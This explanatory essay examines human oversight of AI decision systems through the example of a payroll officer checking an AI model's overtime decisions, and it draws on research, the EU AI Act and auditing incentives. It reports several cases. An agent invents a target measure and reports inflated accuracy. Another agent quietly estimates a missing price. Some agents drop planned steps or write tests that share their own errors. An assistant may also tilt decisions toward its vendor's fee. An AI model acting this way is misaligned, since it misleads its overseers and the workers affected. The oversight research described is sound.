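The payroll officer signs the assistant's list every month. Her signature protects her colleagues only if she can find mistakes in the list, though her employer may well call the signature itself the safeguard. She can get the evidence herself for some of the five properties, but for others she depends on her employer, the *provider* (the vendor, or the developer whose model the vendor uses), or an outside auditor to whom the provider gives access.

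| Property | Question to ask | Evidence that answers it | Who can obtain it | When to renew it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is it right about cases like ours, and which way does it err? | Correct answers for a random sample of claims, approved as well as blocked, with a separate count for each type | Employer, with the reviewer's help | After an update, a new rule or a change in the mix of claims |
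| Reliability | Does it treat the same claim the same way twice? | Repeated and reworded requests | Reviewer for one claim, employer for a rate | After an update or a change of settings |
| Explainability | Can we check its reason against something it didn't write? | The clause and the clock record; planted hints, to test its stated reasoning | Reviewer for the clause and record, provider or auditor for the reasoning | At every decision; hints again with every new model |
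| Observability under drift | Is this still the system we tested? | A saved set of claims, run again; the version, instructions and settings behind each run | Employer for the claims, provider for the version, auditor to confirm it | On a regular schedule and after every notice of change |
| Incentive alignment | Who gains when it is wrong? | The fee, the instructions, and results with and without those instructions | Employer for the fee, provider for the instructions, auditor to confirm them | When the contract, the instructions or the provider's source of income changes |

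The employer can find out more than the officer, mainly because it can set aside time for tests away from the monthly deadline and can use a contract to demand information.

### Why one claim rarely reveals drift or bias

The officer catches a wrong decision when it contradicts something she can look up or already knows. She may know that the clock on the night ward stopped working in March, which the model's developer can't know. She is probably better placed than anyone else to catch errors like this.

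Drift and bias are harder to catch because they show up only across many claims. Suppose she checks 100 claims a month and finds every error, and an update doubles the error rate from 2% to 4%. In about 23% of the months after the update, she would still find two errors or fewer, no more than in a typical month before it. Without the update, she would find four or more errors in about one month in seven. She would need several months of records to detect the change.

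Suppose that 21 claims in a month are borderline, so a fair assistant would be as likely to approve each one as to block it. The assistant blocks 18. Each decision is defensible by itself. If three officers review seven claims each and each sees six blocked, none of them has much reason for suspicion, because a fair assistant would block at least six out of seven about one time in 16. Someone who reviewed all 21 together would have more reason, because a fair assistant would block at least 18 only about once in 1,300 months. But they still couldn't tell from the claims whether the cause was the vendor's fee, a cautious instruction or an unintended effect of training.

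### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person who supervises an AI system is effective at reducing its risks only if they meet four conditions.

*Causal power* means that the human in the loop can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas an admissions officer may only need to be able to ignore a ranking of applicants. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that doesn't work a "pseudo-option". A payroll officer's "reject" button is also a pseudo-option if the software has already sent the payments to the bank when she opens the list.

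*Epistemic access* means the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what would happen if she stepped in. *Self-control* means she can decide what to do and follow through, which requires her to stay attentive. Overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles could be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. *Fitting intentions* means she wants to reduce the risks and gives proper weight to the other interests involved. A racist who oversees university admissions might meet the other three conditions and use those abilities to reject applicants of colour.

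According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible for an outcome, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Awkwardly for employers, this implies that an officer who receives 1,000 claims ten minutes before the deadline and can't see the clock records isn't morally responsible for the errors she misses, even though her name is on the list.

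*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a system whose drone crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those who had one. The finding is about how participants felt, so it doesn't show that those without a choice would have been worse at preventing a crash.

Ordinary working arrangements can undermine the conditions. If the officer must write a report whenever she overrules the assistant but not when she agrees with it, she has a reason to agree. If her manager judges her on whether wages go out on time, holding up a doubtful list counts against her. An assistant that is nearly always right also creates a problem, because it makes sense to watch it less closely. When nothing goes wrong for a while, this can turn into what psychologists call learned carelessness.

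Better design can help with some of this. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that give a set of possible answers, built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people who chose from such a set made more accurate decisions. The payroll officer would then review only the claims where the assistant gives several possible answers, so she would never see those where its only answer is wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that a stimulating job with real autonomy should make it easier to stay attentive and motivated.

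### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some insist that a person keeps discretion over the final decision, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. Having a person approve everything gets round the first kind. The other two assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts this.

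Officials who have the power to disagree with a machine can fail to use it or use it badly. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule software that estimates a defendant's risk, they often do so to detain people it recommended releasing. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score.

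Green's second objection is that the rules make flawed systems look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but when critics complained, it called the algorithm only a second opinion. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has the influence that worried the court.

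Oversight rules also shift blame for errors from the vendor and agency leaders, who choose the system and decide how staff will use it, to the official who approved the decision. Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the agency expects of them. The public would then review the justification, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm.

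Sterz and colleagues accept much of this evidence but think it is too early to give up on oversight. They point to cases where people caught errors. In one, which Green also mentions, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues also argue that nobody can fairly dismiss oversight without first saying what effective oversight would be.

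The two positions are closer than they look, because Green would require evidence that oversight works and the four conditions suggest what to look for. Better training and software might resolve his first objection, which depends on how well people perform today, but not his objection about blame, which he says would hold even if reviewers were reliable. In the payroll case, the hospital's managers chose the assistant, the contract and the deadline, so they should answer for the errors those choices made likely.

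### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from more than 100 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. On average, a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone, although many organisations assume the combination will beat either one. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. The combination did better than the human alone when the human was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

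Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

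These two results are compatible. If the payroll officer gets 80% of claims right alone, the assistant gets 95% alone, and she gets 90% with its help, her accuracy has risen by ten points but is still five points below what the hospital would get from the assistant alone. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The officer could try this by taking the night claims herself and leaving weekday claims to the assistant.

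AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also varied widely, measuring things as different as speed and creative quality. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding about dividing up work as a hypothesis, because the experiments that divided it up may have differed from the rest in other ways.

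The purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, so a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth keeping if she stops one disastrous payment a year.

### What a check is worth

Whether to pay for a check depends on what it can be expected to save:

$$\text{cost of a check} < \text{error rate} \times \text{detection rate} \times \text{loss per error}$$

The *detection rate* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose 2% of decisions are wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, and each error costs $5,000. Of 1,000 decisions, 20 are wrong. The reviewer catches 12 of them and saves $60,000, or $60 per decision, so checking a decision is worthwhile if it costs less than $60. The other rows below use invented figures to show how much this limit can vary.

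| Situation | Error rate | Detection rate | Loss per error | A check is worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert reviewer, large payments | 2% | 60% | $5,000 | $60.00 |
| Tired reviewer | 2% | 30% | $5,000 | $30.00 |
| Better assistant, inattentive reviewer | 0.5% | 30% | $5,000 | $7.50 |
| Ordinary overtime claims | 2% | 60% | $200 | $2.40 |
| Only the tenth of overtime claims that the assistant is least sure of | 12% | 60% | $200 | $14.40 |

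At $30 an hour, $2.40 pays for less than five minutes of the officer's time. If the claims the assistant is least sure of contain most of its errors, it is better for her to check those properly than to glance at everything. Fewer errors get through in the third row than in the first, at 3.5 per 1,000 decisions compared with eight, because the assistant has improved by more than the reviewer has declined.

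The formula works only if she can still prevent the loss when she finds the error. It also leaves out the harm she does by overruling correct decisions. If she wrongly overrules 1% of them at a cost of $500 each, each check is worth about $4.90 less. The loss should include what errors cost the nurses, which an employer may forget because it doesn't pay that part.

Fatigue can make checks cost more than they save by the afternoon. Suppose each check costs $45 and would save an average of $100 if the reviewer caught every error. She catches 60% of errors in her first hour and five percentage points fewer in each hour after that. In the fourth hour she catches 45%, so the average check saves exactly what it costs. Over an eight-hour day she averages 42.5%, so the average check saves $42.50, which is less than its cost. An employer who measured only her first hour would think that checks saved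 $60 each.

Finding out how quickly real reviewers tire takes measurement. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion and time pressure among the things that weaken oversight, but they argue for this from psychology and didn't measure it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) offers a hint. In that study, 56 people, mostly computing students, saw an AI's answers to questions about seven videos. After each video, they said whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar task, use it and verify the result, or delegate the task completely. With each further video, the odds of choosing a more trusting option rose by about 22%, even after the researchers accounted for how much people said they trusted the system.

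Tiredness may be the reason, although the session was meant to take only 15 minutes. Growing familiarity may also explain it, and the study can't separate the two. Participants chose verification 59% of the time and full delegation 12% of the time. They chose verification more often than not even when they gave the system the highest trust rating. These choices were intentions, and Chiatti and colleagues didn't observe whether anyone would have checked.

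An employer can measure what share of errors its own reviewers catch by planting some. If it slips 50 wrong decisions into the officer's lists over a few months and she catches 30, her rate is probably between 46% and 74%. The employer must tell her it does this, and must remove the planted errors she misses before wages go out. Planted errors would also give her something to find when the assistant makes few mistakes of its own.

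### How people supervise agents

When the assistant is an AI agent, the reviewer has to judge what it did as well as what it produced. Software developers have more experience with this than most people. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from one company.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and divided the work into pieces small enough to test. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards they reviewed the results, which was hard because there was so much code and they hadn't written it. When they asked for a correction, they often had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed something else.

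To keep up, they relied on four rules of thumb:

- If the plan was good, the work is probably good.
- If the code passes its tests, it is correct.
- A quick look will reveal any serious problem.
- When the subject is unfamiliar, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these rules as necessary ways of coping with too much to check. They may be right, but the first rule is risky, because coding agents in the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich abandoned 28% of their planned steps. How well the second rule works depends on who wrote the tests. An agent that has misunderstood the overtime agreement can write a test containing the same misunderstanding and pass it.

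The fourth rule leads people to check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought it looked right, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." A review like this may take as much effort as an expert's and catch far fewer mistakes. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is weak evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

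In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use the same agent on a task that a large company had set for job applicants. The professionals had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, and the instructions said so. Left to itself, the agent made up a measure of leaving from the same information it used to make predictions, and reported accuracy of 90% or more. Similarly, if a suspicious claim is defined as one for more than ten hours, the number of hours will predict suspicion almost perfectly.

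Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 submitted one with this fault. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid work. People with more data science expertise tended to question the agent's assumptions, and finished less. Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. Because the study had only 20 participants, Ma and colleagues present these patterns as hypotheses. An employer that counts only finished work would still reward the reviewers who check least.

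Software companies try to make checking easier by showing a *trace*, a record of the agent's steps and reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces, with 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of the 12, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

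The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process look tidy while hiding a mistake inside one step.

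The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new display that included the list of requirements and assumptions. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

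The new display saved time but didn't help people catch more errors, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect this was partly because the display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met. People spent about four minutes on each answer to reach a detection rate of 54%, close to the 60% in the cost formula. The rate could easily be lower in ordinary work. Several participants said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, and a reviewer who expects one error in 50 has less reason to keep looking than one who keeps finding them.

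### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As Sterz and colleagues quote it from the text that the European Parliament approved in March 2024, the overseer must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

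- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

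These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review.

Much of the list fits the four conditions. The powers to override and interrupt provide causal power, and the duties to understand and interpret provide epistemic access. Little in the list directly matches fitting intentions, since the law mostly regulates what people do. Sterz and colleagues also find the list uneven, because it requires something as specific as a stop button and something as vague as understanding, and names one psychological bias out of many. It also doesn't mention understanding the system's inputs, which is where the payroll assistant went wrong when it used the rota instead of the clock records.

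None of the five items specifies how many errors an overseer has to catch. A hospital could train the officer, warn her about over-reliance and give her a working stop button without finding out whether she catches 60% of wrong decisions or 10%. Article 14 does require oversight to be effective, and Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what "effective" means. The share of planted errors she catches would give a court or the hospital some evidence of whether her oversight is effective.

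The officer also cannot fulfil the duty to monitor for unexpected performance by reading claims alone. She would need the test results and version records that her employer and the vendor hold.

### Who checks the provider, and who pays?

Even a diligent employer has to take a provider's word for which snapshot of the model the provider tested, what its training rewarded and what instructions the provider gave it, unless someone independent confirms these details.

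One option is to let outside evaluators work inside an AI company. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, as the news agency ANI reported that month. Embedded evaluators could in principle examine a model before its release and see changes that never appear in a public log. How much customers learn will depend on whether the evaluators can publish their findings without the company's permission, and whether the company can end their access if it dislikes the results.

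An audit is itself a credence good, because the people who rely on the report usually can't tell how hard the auditor looked. If the provider chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an audit brings in $100,000 a year and the auditor hopes to keep the work for four more years. A critical report could cost it $400,000 in future fees, while a lenient one costs it nothing unless somebody discovers the leniency. Even an honest auditor may stop looking for problems sooner because of this incentive.

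Customers could pay instead, but an audit of a widely used model helps every customer, so each would rather let another one pay. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a similar problem among individual users: handing work to AI without verifying it can suit each person while lowering the standards that everyone depends on. The paper uses a theoretical model to suggest that shared norms and institutions can solve this problem.

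For audits, one such institution would be a fund that every provider pays into, run by a body that assigns the auditors so that providers couldn't shop for a lenient one. The body could also have a second auditor repeat a sample of the tests, so a careless first auditor would risk being caught. This costs more, and it still depends on providers giving auditors enough access.

The payroll officer's employer needs to know what the auditor examined, whoever pays for the audit. An evaluator who works for the model's developer may never see the vendor's instruction to block doubtful claims, because the vendor adds it later. The employer should ask the vendor when the audit took place, which snapshot of the model the auditor tested, and whether the test included the vendor's instructions.
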